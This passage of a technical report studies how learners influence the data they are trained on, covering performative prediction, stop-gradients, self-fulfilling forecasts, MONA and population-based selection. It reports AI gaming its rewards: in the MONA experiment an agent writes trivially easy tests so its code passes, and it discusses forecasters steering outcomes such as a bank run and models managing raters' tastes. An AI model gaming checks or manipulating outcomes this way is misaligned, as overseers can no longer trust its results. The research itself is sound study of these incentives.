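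Repeated retraining leads to the stable model. In the coin example, each fit gives θ(next) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from 0, the values are 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, approaching 0.25.

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions on the data and the loss:

- A change in the parameters shifts the data by at most ε times the size of the change. The paper measures the shift by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
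- The gradient of the loss changes by at most β times the size of any change in the data or the parameters.
- The loss curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least *m*, a property known as strong convexity.

If ε is smaller than *m*/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/*m*. Taking gradient steps instead of fully refitting also converges, under a somewhat stricter limit on ε. For each condition, the paper constructs a case in which retraining fails without it. Retraining fails, for example, when the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. The forecasts then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

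The same assumptions limit the distance between stable and optimal models to 2*L*ε/*m*, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change. This bound requires the loss to curve. The reward in the payoff example is a straight line in *p*, so the bound does not apply, and the stable and optimal policies are as far apart as two policies can be. Subtracting a penalty of 25(*p* − 0.5)² from the reward adds curvature. The stable policy then has *p* = 0.4 and the optimal one *p* = 0.6, but before the penalty they earn only 7 and 8 out of a possible 10.

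Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that a learner can reach stability on average, however sharply the data respond to its model, by drawing the model at random from a mixture. The contrary outcome, which occurs only when the forecast is below 0.5, gives an idea of how. A forecaster that reports 0.5 half the time and slightly less the other half faces each outcome equally often, and no fixed forecast does appreciably better on those outcomes.

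Mandal finds that this does not carry over completely to reinforcement learning, where the policy also changes which states the agent visits. A learning rule that keeps moving probability towards actions with higher estimated value can reach what Mandal calls local stability in any environment. Global stability, the direct counterpart of the original idea, requires a limit on how much the transitions between states can change. Local stability weights states by how often the deployed policy visits them, so a policy can be locally stable even when a rival has an advantage in states that the deployed policy rarely reaches.

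One of Mandal's lemmas shows that a policy is locally stable exactly when the ordinary policy gradient, calculated in the environment that the policy has brought about, offers no improvement. Local stability is therefore the target of ordinary policy gradient methods. In both kinds of stability, the rival policy "does not receive its own performative effect". The two kinds coincide in the one-state payoff example, where Mandal's guarantee leads to always taking both boxes.

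### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Cooper and Hudson, 2023) studies an AI system whose only job is to make forecasts. The forecaster reports probabilities and receives a score once the outcome is known. A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports its true beliefs, as long as the report does not affect the outcome. In the paper's setting, the report does affect the outcome, and a function *f* gives the true probabilities that follow from each report. A report is a fixed point if it equals the probabilities it brings about.

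Their example is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The function they choose to relate the forecast to the probability of a run has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so those forecasts would be accurate once published. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the score is twice the probability reported for what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. A forecaster that counts its own influence does best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and gives an expected score of 0.892. An accurate report of 10 or 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.82.

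The truncated gradient for this rule is 4(*f*(*r*) − *r*), where *r* is the reported probability of a run. It moves the report towards the probability that the report currently causes, and vanishes only at a fixed point. Training that starts from a report below 60 per cent ends at 10 per cent, and training that starts above 60 per cent ends at 90. The forecast is accurate either way, but the bank probably survives only in the first case. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer this to a forecaster that selects an outcome for the score it would earn, but they stress that accuracy alone does not make a fixed point desirable.

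Under any strictly proper scoring rule, where only the true probabilities score best, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning that the outcome's probabilities match the forecast once it has been made. Repeated gradient steps that hold the outcome's probabilities fixed converge to a nearby fixed point if the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast. Ordinary training on data has the same effect on average, because the network makes a forecast, an outcome follows, and the gradient moves the forecast towards that outcome as though the outcome had been fixed in advance.

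Oesterheld and colleagues used simulations to measure how inaccurate a forecaster becomes when it takes its own influence on the outcome into account. They generated 1,000 random linear responses over five possible outcomes and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the report with the highest expected score was on average 0.100 from the true probabilities and 0.152 from the fixed point, measured as straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. For a question with two outcomes, a distance of 0.1 is the difference between forecasting 50 and 57 per cent. Inaccuracy correlated only moderately (0.31) with how strongly the outcome could respond to the forecast. The setting is artificial, and the simulations did not train any forecaster, so the claim that stop-gradients lead to fixed points rests on the proofs.

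A better scoring rule is only a partial alternative to truncation. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep forecasts as close to accurate as the designer likes, even when the forecaster takes its influence on the outcome into account. These rules penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than at others. They also prove that no rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes.

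They also remark that policy gradients would lead back to the score-maximising report. This seems to conflict with the −5 in the payoff example, but the environment responds to different things in the two cases. A forecaster trained by policy gradients draws a report at random and publishes it, and readers react to that report. Their reaction therefore affects the report's score, as the forecast does when a copy has the agent's seed. In the payoff example with separate draws, the predictor reacts to a probability that no single round reveals.

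### Putting the term back

An algorithm can include the response term if it has an estimate of how the environment reacts. In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the policy gradient theorem for environments that shift with the policy and build a training algorithm on it. In the payoff example, such a theorem adds the 10 by which each action's average reward rises per unit of *p*, bringing the total to +5. Basu and colleagues report that their algorithm gets better results on standard test environments than earlier algorithms that aim for stability. Those algorithms pursue a different target, so the comparison mainly confirms that the choice of target matters. Chen and Huang likewise prove that a constant gap separates stable from optimal policies in their setting.

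Data from a single fixed policy cannot show how the refitted model's response changes with the policy. If an agent has always chosen by flipping a fair coin, for example, its data contain only forecasts fitted to that policy. To estimate the missing derivative, the engineer has to vary the policy, as Chen and Huang do by comparing two policies on either side of the current one, or know how the other party learns.

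LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness") uses the opponent's learning rule to differentiate through the opponent's next update. Suppose the opponent is the gradual predictor, whose estimate *q* moves a fraction η of the way towards *p* at each refit. The forecast after one refit is *q* + η(*p* − *q*), so the agent's gradient is −5 + 10η. At η = 0.1 this is −4, and the agent still learns to take both boxes.

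Looking ahead *k* refits changes the gradient to −5 + 10(1 − (1 − η)^*k*). With η = 0.1, the gradient becomes positive at the seventh refit and is almost +5 after 100. Including the response from only one refit can therefore leave behaviour unchanged, which is a good reason to plan over many updates, as the method of Lu and colleagues does. Including the response also requires the right learning rule. In the 2026 work on belief-based opponent shaping, the opponent's update takes the agent's parameters as an input, so differentiating the agent's later reward through that update would give the response term directly.

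Two-level training applies the idea to reward models. Engineers treat one model's training as an inner problem and adjust the other model while accounting for how the inner solution will change. In the padding example, the score for padding is 3 minus 0.1 for each percentage point of padding. If the language model's reward from padding is the percentage of padding, *x*, times this score, the reward is 3*x* − 0.1*x*². The truncated gradient, 3 − 0.1*x*, reaches zero at 30 per cent, where padding earns nothing. The full gradient, 3 − 0.2*x*, reaches zero at 15 per cent, where padding has a score of 1.5 and earns 22.5 because raters see too little padding to tire of it.

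Few developers would want to train a language model in this way, since they would be rewarding it for managing its raters' tastes. Putting the developers' choice at the outer level is more attractive. Suppose they want 10 per cent padding and can subtract a penalty *c* from the score for padding. The language model, trained on the truncated gradient, settles at 30 − 10*c* per cent. Developers who account for this response would set *c* to 2. Developers who treat the model's current answers as fixed data would see no benefit from any penalty, because a penalty doesn't change answers already written. Applying the stop-gradient to the developers' calculation is therefore a mistake, although it is a safeguard in the language model's training.

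### Leaving the term out on purpose

Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned this safeguard into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The agent is trained to optimise each step only for that step's reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The agent's foresight therefore comes from the overseer and not from the results the agent obtains.

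In the test-writing experiment, a language-model agent writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the share of the agent's tests that it passes. The agent thus helps to set the standard for its next step, much as a language model's answers help to fit its next reward model.

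Farquhar and colleagues trained versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash with ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the tests with the later reward for the code, and with MONA, which does not. Both methods used the same rewards and ran with ten random seeds each. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, a prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think the prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

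Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. For example, the expected output was the same every time, so the code only had to produce that output. The measured reward was high, but the code did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the model had not written. MONA's measured reward was lower and its code did better on the separate tests. The MONA runs also tried easy tests during training, but nothing reinforced them because the later reward for the code did not count towards the tests.

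The result is clean partly because the experimenters built the problem around a two-step shortcut. MONA does not prevent one-step shortcuts, such as code that looks up the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point this out and add that an agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. They do not recommend the method for current systems.

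The payoff example shows the same trade-off. A learner that optimises each round alone gets −5 from one-boxing. If an overseer who understands the predictor adds a bonus of 10 for one-boxing, the gradient becomes +5 and the learner one-boxes. An overseer who doesn't want the learner to influence the predictor leaves out the bonus, and the learner takes both boxes even if it could have worked out the predictor's response itself.

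### Whether the omitted path is causal

A stop-gradient changes what a learner optimises but not the environment. The forecast follows *p* whether or not the training code accounts for this, so when an agent is trained on the signal −5, its reward falls to 5 as the predictor catches up.

A training signal that ignores the refitted model's response omits a chain of ordinary causes in the unrolled diagram. *Performative Prediction* similarly describes the data that a deployed model produces as the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters. MONA's analysis uses causal influence diagrams, and the incentives that MONA removes concern later states and rewards that the agent's action causes.

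Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, offer a reading closer to Newcomb's problem. They split the forecaster into two players, one that chooses the report and one that chooses beliefs to match the report's effects. Each player treats the other's choice as given, and the equilibria are the fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson note that the same game describes a causal decision theorist who believes that its report affects the outcome only acausally. This correctly describes how the trained forecaster behaves, but the belief would be false in the bank example. Readers withdraw their money because they have read the forecast, and a causal decision theorist who knew that would take this effect into account.

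A predictor that has the agent's weights is a better case for the Newcomb reading. In self-play, two copies with shared weights may choose at the same moment, and the code usually treats the opponent's copy as fixed, which drops a term from the gradient. With the payoffs used here, the truncated gradient trains both copies to defect and earn 5, while the full gradient would train them to cooperate and earn 10. Giving each move credit for more rounds would not close this gap, because neither copy's move affects the other's. But an engineer who updates the shared weights changes both copies, so the dropped term still measures a causal effect of training, one that comes through the policy rather than the action.

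A correctly calculated gradient does not include mere correlation. The predictor that relies only on age, sex and education may be right about most agents, but its forecast does not change when engineers retrain an agent, so d*q*/d*p* is 0 and the full and truncated gradients are both −5. The response term would be non-causal only if an engineer coded *q* = *p* for such a predictor. Training would then optimise for a gain of 10 that no change to the agent produces.

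## Selection among whole policies

Policy-gradient training adjusts a policy in small steps, and its usual estimate of each step leaves out the refitted model's response to the policy. Some training processes don't make this estimate, and instead run several complete policies, add up each one's reward and keep the best. Evolutionary search does this over many generations, copying successful policies with small random changes. Population-based training combines selection with ordinary learning by training several learners in parallel and regularly overwriting the worst with copies of the best. Engineers do something similar by hand when they save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and release the one with the highest score.

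### What a comparison of policies measures

The argument for selecting among whole policies is that running a policy is an intervention on the policy, so everything it brings about counts towards its score, including the refitted model's response. This holds whether the model responds to recorded actions, a copy of the weights or a newspaper report, and engineers don't need to know how it learns.

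Suppose each candidate in the payoff example has its own predictor, which engineers refit to that candidate's choices. Once the predictors have adjusted, a one-boxer earns 10 a round and a two-boxer earns 5. Policies that mix the two choices earn more the more often they take one box, so selection moves towards *p* = 1.

This works only if the scores come late enough. Against the gradual predictor with η = 0.1, a one-boxer earns 5 − 10 × 0.9^(*t* − 1) more in round *t* than a two-boxer that starts from the same forecast. This difference is negative for the first seven rounds and positive from the eighth, whatever the starting forecast. A process that scores only the last round of each trial therefore needs trials of at least eight rounds to favour the one-boxer, about half the length it needs if it compares averages.

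Choosing a checkpoint raises the same problem. Suppose training on the truncated gradient moves an agent slowly from *p* = 1 to *p* = 0, and the predictor tracks the change. Engineers save three checkpoints and later test them all against the latest predictor, which forecasts two-boxing.

| Checkpoint | Reward recorded during training | Reward in the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Early (*p* = 1) | 10 | 0 |
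| Middle (*p* = 0.5) | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Last (*p* = 0) | 5 | 5 |

The first checkpoint scored best during training, but the last scores best in the later test. Every checkpoint faces the same predictor in the later test, which makes the test look fairer but leaves out how the predictor would respond to each one. Developers run this kind of test when they compare versions of a language model using only the newest reward model.

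Scores can also mislead if the candidates differ in more than their policies. If all the one-boxers happen to face a predictor that always forecasts one-boxing, and all the two-boxers face one that always forecasts two-boxing, the two groups earn 10 and 5, just as they would with refitted predictors. Swapping the predictors would reveal that they are fixed, because the two-boxers would then earn 15 and the one-boxers 0. Assigning policies to predictors at random avoids the problem.

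### One predictor for the whole pool

In the earlier fleet with one model for all its cars, half the cars were one-boxers. If the share of one-boxers is *s* instead, they earn 10*s* on average and the two-boxers earn 10*s* + 5. Selection therefore favours taking both boxes at every *s*, even though the fleet's average reward, 5 + 5*s*, falls as one-boxers disappear.

The share of one-boxers can fall quickly. If each type's numbers in the next generation are proportional to its total reward, the share goes from *s* to 2*s*²/(1 + *s*).

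| Generation | Share of one-boxers | One-boxers' reward | Two-boxers' reward | Pool average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.0 | 14.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 78% | 7.8 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 56% | 5.6 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 23% | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Every comparison along the way picks the higher scorer, and the pool ends up with about half its original reward.

The same point settled an argument in the comments on Demski's 2019 forum post *IID vs Myopia*. A commenter had argued that evolutionary training is more likely than gradient descent to produce systems that influence later rounds. In the commenter's example, a network must predict random labels in one round, so it can't beat chance, but a large value of one parameter makes the next round's examples easier. Gradient descent would not favour raising this parameter, but the commenter expected evolution to raise it,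 because networks with the large value would do better in the next round. Demski pointed out that every network in the population would get the easier examples, so the ones that produced them would have no advantage, and the commenter agreed. One-boxers in a pool are worse off than these networks, because they also give up 5 to produce the benefit.

Demski also objected that evolutionary methods assume an environment that engineers can simulate or reset for each candidate. A predictor that is itself a network meets this condition because engineers can copy it. They can't simulate or reset a city's drivers, so the closest a car maker could come to meeting the condition would be to deploy each policy in a different city.

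One-boxing can survive in a shared environment if the predictor can tell the types apart. Suppose it recognises an agent's type in a share *w* of encounters and otherwise forecasts from the pool's average behaviour. One-boxers then earn 10*w* − 5 more than two-boxers, whatever the mix of types, so selection favours them when *w* is above one half.

Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, study a game of this sort, in which predictors are matched at random with players whose type they can observe. One type takes its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and takes one box. The other ignores its predictability and takes both. Given that the predictors can predict, evolution favours the first type. Albert and Heiner prove that this does not depend on unusual assumptions about causation, which makes sense because a player's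 type precedes and causes the prediction. But the result requires predictors that observe types. A model fitted to a mixed log that doesn't record who made each choice would treat the two types alike.

### Repeating what has worked

Albert and Heiner's players inherit a way of deciding. A learner can also adjust its own choices by repeating whichever one has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that as the record grows, the average reward that has followed each choice approaches the value that evidential decision theory gives it, and calls the proof trivial. The learner therefore one-boxes against the earlier predictor, which is 90 per cent accurate.

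The result does not imply that such a learner always one-boxes, because the averages depend on which past problems count as similar. If an agent always chooses by tossing a fair coin and faces a copy with its own random numbers, taking both boxes has the higher average in its log, as before. But if we combine the logs of two fleets, one that always takes one box and one that always takes both, each with its own refitted predictor, taking one box has the higher average. The results differ because the coin-tossing agent makes all its choices under one policy, whereas each choice in the combined log reveals which policy produced it.

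The agent's habits also affect which choice gets better immediate results. If the predictor always predicts the agent's last choice, and the agent repeats that choice with probability *r* and switches otherwise, then one-boxing averages 10*r* and two-boxing averages 15 − 10*r*. An agent that repeats itself more than three times in four therefore gets better immediate results on average from one-boxing, because its previous choice was usually one-boxing too.

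This correlation explains why some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated, but cooperation was harder to produce than the first five runs suggest. In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs mostly cooperated. The researchers had to start the game as if the agent had just cooperated, and give the agent one made-up memory of defecting after a defection. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. Once established, cooperation could last through runs of 50,000 steps, but they did not prove that it would continue indefinitely.

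### Scores from an overseer

A selection process must score each candidate, and the score is sometimes someone's estimate of the result. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyses an agent that picks actions to get the highest score from an overseer. He intends this as a model of reinforcement learning in which the overseer represents the reward function. The overseer scores each action by its expected utility, which it can calculate either by conditioning on the action or by treating the action as an intervention. The system therefore contains two decision theories, the agent's and the one implicit in the scores.

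Whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's scoring method determines the behaviour depends on what the overseer sees. If the overseer sees the reward, also knowing the action doesn't change its estimate. Both scoring methods then give the reward itself, and the agent chooses by its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only the action, the score depends on the action and on how the overseer evaluates it. Causal and evidential agents then agree about what to do, because the action causes the score.

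In the example with a predictor that is 90 per cent accurate, conditioning on the agent's choice favours taking one box, while intervening on it favours taking both.

| Overseer | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the reward | Both boxes | One box |
| Sees only the action, scores by conditioning | One box | One box |
| Sees only the action, scores by intervening | Both boxes | Both boxes |

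An overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees that, once the agent has acted, conditioning gives the most accurate estimate of what it has earned. But if she scores the agent that way, it will take one box, which she considers a mistake. She can either report an estimate she knows is less accurate or accept the one-boxing.

A reward model can introduce a decision theory that nobody chose. If engineers fit the model to a log of actions and payoffs that leaves out the forecasts, it learns the average payoff that followed each action, which is the conditional value. An agent trained on the model's scores will one-box if one-boxers did better in the log, even if the agent reasons causally.

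Oesterheld concludes that developers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer score actions before it learns their consequences. This would make the scores less accurate, which could slow learning. His proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world. Most real overseers would see something of both the action and its results, a case the proofs do not cover.

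### An outer loop around short-sighted learners

Engineers sometimes want a learner to ignore its influence on later rounds. For example, a news service may want its recommender to predict what readers will click without making them more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call a change in the data caused by the learner "auto-induced distributional shift". They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist. Their experiments test whether adding a selection process reveals hidden incentives.

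Ordinary learning algorithms passed two tests, almost never giving up present reward for a later benefit. In the first, the agent plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own last move, with the discount factor at 0. In the second, a learner forecasts two numbers that are both 0 on average, and is scored by squared error. If its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number has no variance in the next round and is easy to forecast. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and reduces the next round's error by an amount that depends on how variable the first number is.

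Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training as an outer loop. After each interval, it replaced the worst-performing 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent, judged by their results in the last round, and randomly changed the learning rates. Many learners cooperated, although each was still trained only on its immediate reward. Cooperation was more common when selection was more frequent and the population larger (they tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners). They explain that a large population is more likely to include a few learners that do unusually well by cooperating, which selection then copies.

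This supports the argument that selection measures the effect of a whole policy, because each learner played against its own past and so had its own predictor. It's less obvious why selection after every round should favour cooperation. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches. The table shows each learner's choice and reward, using the payoffs from this report's example.

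| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learners 3 to 5 | Selection copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both, 15 | One, 10 | One, 10 | Learner 1 onto 2 |
| 2 | Both, 5 | Both, 15 | One, 10 | Learner 2 onto 1 |
| 3 | Both, 5 | Both, 5 | One, 10 | Learner 3 onto 1 |
| 4 | One, 0 | Both, 5 | One, 10 | Learner 3 onto 1 |
| 5 | One, 10 | Both, 5 | One, 10 | Learner 3 onto 2 |
| 6 | One, 10 | One, 0 | One, 10 | Learner 3 onto 2 |
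| 7 | One, 10 | One, 10 | One, 10 | No change |

They work through the first two rounds and write that the cycle then repeats. But under their rules, both two-boxers earn 5 in the third round, and copies of the one-boxers replace them. Switching to two boxes raises an agent's payoff for only one round, while the penalty lasts as long as the policy.

With a slower predictor, the same process would favour two-boxing. If each learner had the gradual predictor with η = 0.1, and every forecast started at one-boxing, the first two-boxer would still earn 12.3 in the fourth round. Selection would copy two-boxing onto one more learner each round, and after four rounds no one-boxer would be left to copy. Rewards would then fall towards 5.

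Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training reveals the incentive in two ways. It can evaluate learners over a longer period than their own training does, and it can exploit the correlation between a learner's present policy and its last move. In separate tests of these explanations, an outer loop that applied REINFORCE to the summed reward of the last *T* rounds produced cooperation only when *T* was above 1, which fits the first. Their evidence for the second comes from the Q-learners, which had no outer loop.

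They also built a simple model of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article raises their interest in that type, and readers who like what they see visit more often. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and shifted the mix of readers faster. Selection went with more shift than ordinary training only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent, and with less shift below that level. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy alone can increase the shift, but not how strong the effect is on real sites, because the designers built the feedback into the model.

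### Swapping environments, and relatives in the population

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called "context swapping". They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and move the learners between copies after every step. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to the next learner to arrive. In the payoff example, this makes separate predictors work like a pooled one, since each learner's forecast depends on another learner's choice. Taking both boxes, the short-sighted behaviour the engineers want, then scores 5 more than taking one.

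In both tests, context swapping brought cooperation down to almost the level seen without selection, except when the population was small and selection was frequent. With ten learners and selection every round, up to 20 per cent of moves were still cooperative. Context swapping did not work in the news model, where it slowed learning without selection and made no significant difference to the shift with selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the site become so different that the best behaviour in one may not be the best in another.

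Correlation between learners may explain the exception. Population-based training copies learners, so the previous learner to use an environment may well be a copy of the current one. Suppose this happens with probability *r*, and otherwise the previous learner is a random member of the population. One-boxers then earn 10*r* − 5 more than two-boxers, so selection favours them when *r* is above one half. This condition is Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain why animals help relatives. Here *r* corresponds to relatedness, 10 to the benefit and 5 to the cost.

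This is a problem for the claim that selection measures a policy's causal effect. If an engineer changed one learner from two-boxing to one-boxing, that learner would earn 5 less, because its forecast depends on the previous occupant. Selection can still increase the number of one-boxers, because one-boxers tend to take over from other one-boxers. The policy is evidence about a forecast that it does not cause, as an action is in Newcomb's problem.

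A defender of the causal account could correctly answer that the learners resemble each other because they have a common ancestor, and that changing the ancestor would have changed them all. But the selection process compares the scores of individual learners without testing what changing an ancestor would do. Those scores combine the effect of a learner's policy with the effect of having relatives in the same environment. To separate the two effects, an engineer would have to assign learners to environments at random or give each policy its own environment.

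### Episodic training and myopia

Engineers often train on short episodes and expect a learner that ignores everything beyond the current one. *IID vs Myopia* corrects Demski's earlier confusion between episodic tasks and myopia. In an episodic task, nothing done in one episode affects another, so a learner gains nothing by looking further ahead. Myopia is a property of what the learner aims at, and Demski defines it by how much each reward counts toward each decision. Under "absolute myopia", only the next reward counts, and under episodic myopia, every reward in the same episode does. Predicting a sequence one item at a time is myopic without being episodic, because earlier items matter but the learner aims only to get the next one right.

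Rounds against a refitted model are not episodic, because the model carries over from one to the next. Suppose engineers divide the rounds into episodes of ten anyway, and credit each choice only with rewards from its own episode. Against the predictor that repeats the last choice, a learner that knows the round number would learn the earlier plan of taking both boxes only in the tenth round. Each episode would then begin with an unfavourable forecast and earn 95, whereas always taking one box would earn 100. An outer loop that compared learners over many episodes, each learner with its own predictor, would favour always taking one box, although training within episodes gives no incentive to do so in the last round.

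Absolute myopia doesn't prevent every kind of influence either. Demski notes that it allows a forecaster to choose among self-fulfilling forecasts, because the benefit is part of the reward the forecaster is supposed to maximise. The forecaster that called a bank run certain gained from its influence immediately, so it didn't need to value later rounds.

Demski conjectures that no training process will produce a system that eventually makes every change that would improve the results of some of its decisions without worsening the results of others. Against a predictor that reads the policy, switching from two boxes to one in every round is such a change, because every round then pays more. Selection with separate predictors would find this change. He calls the conjecture vague and says one reason to doubt it is that systems able to modify themselves often become more consistent.

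He doubts evolution as a counterexample because of how engineers would carry it out. They might evolve a trading program on past stock prices, implicitly assuming that its trades never move the market. In the payoff example, the equivalent would be using a recorded series of forecasts. Every candidate would face the same series, so taking both boxes would score 5 more in every round.
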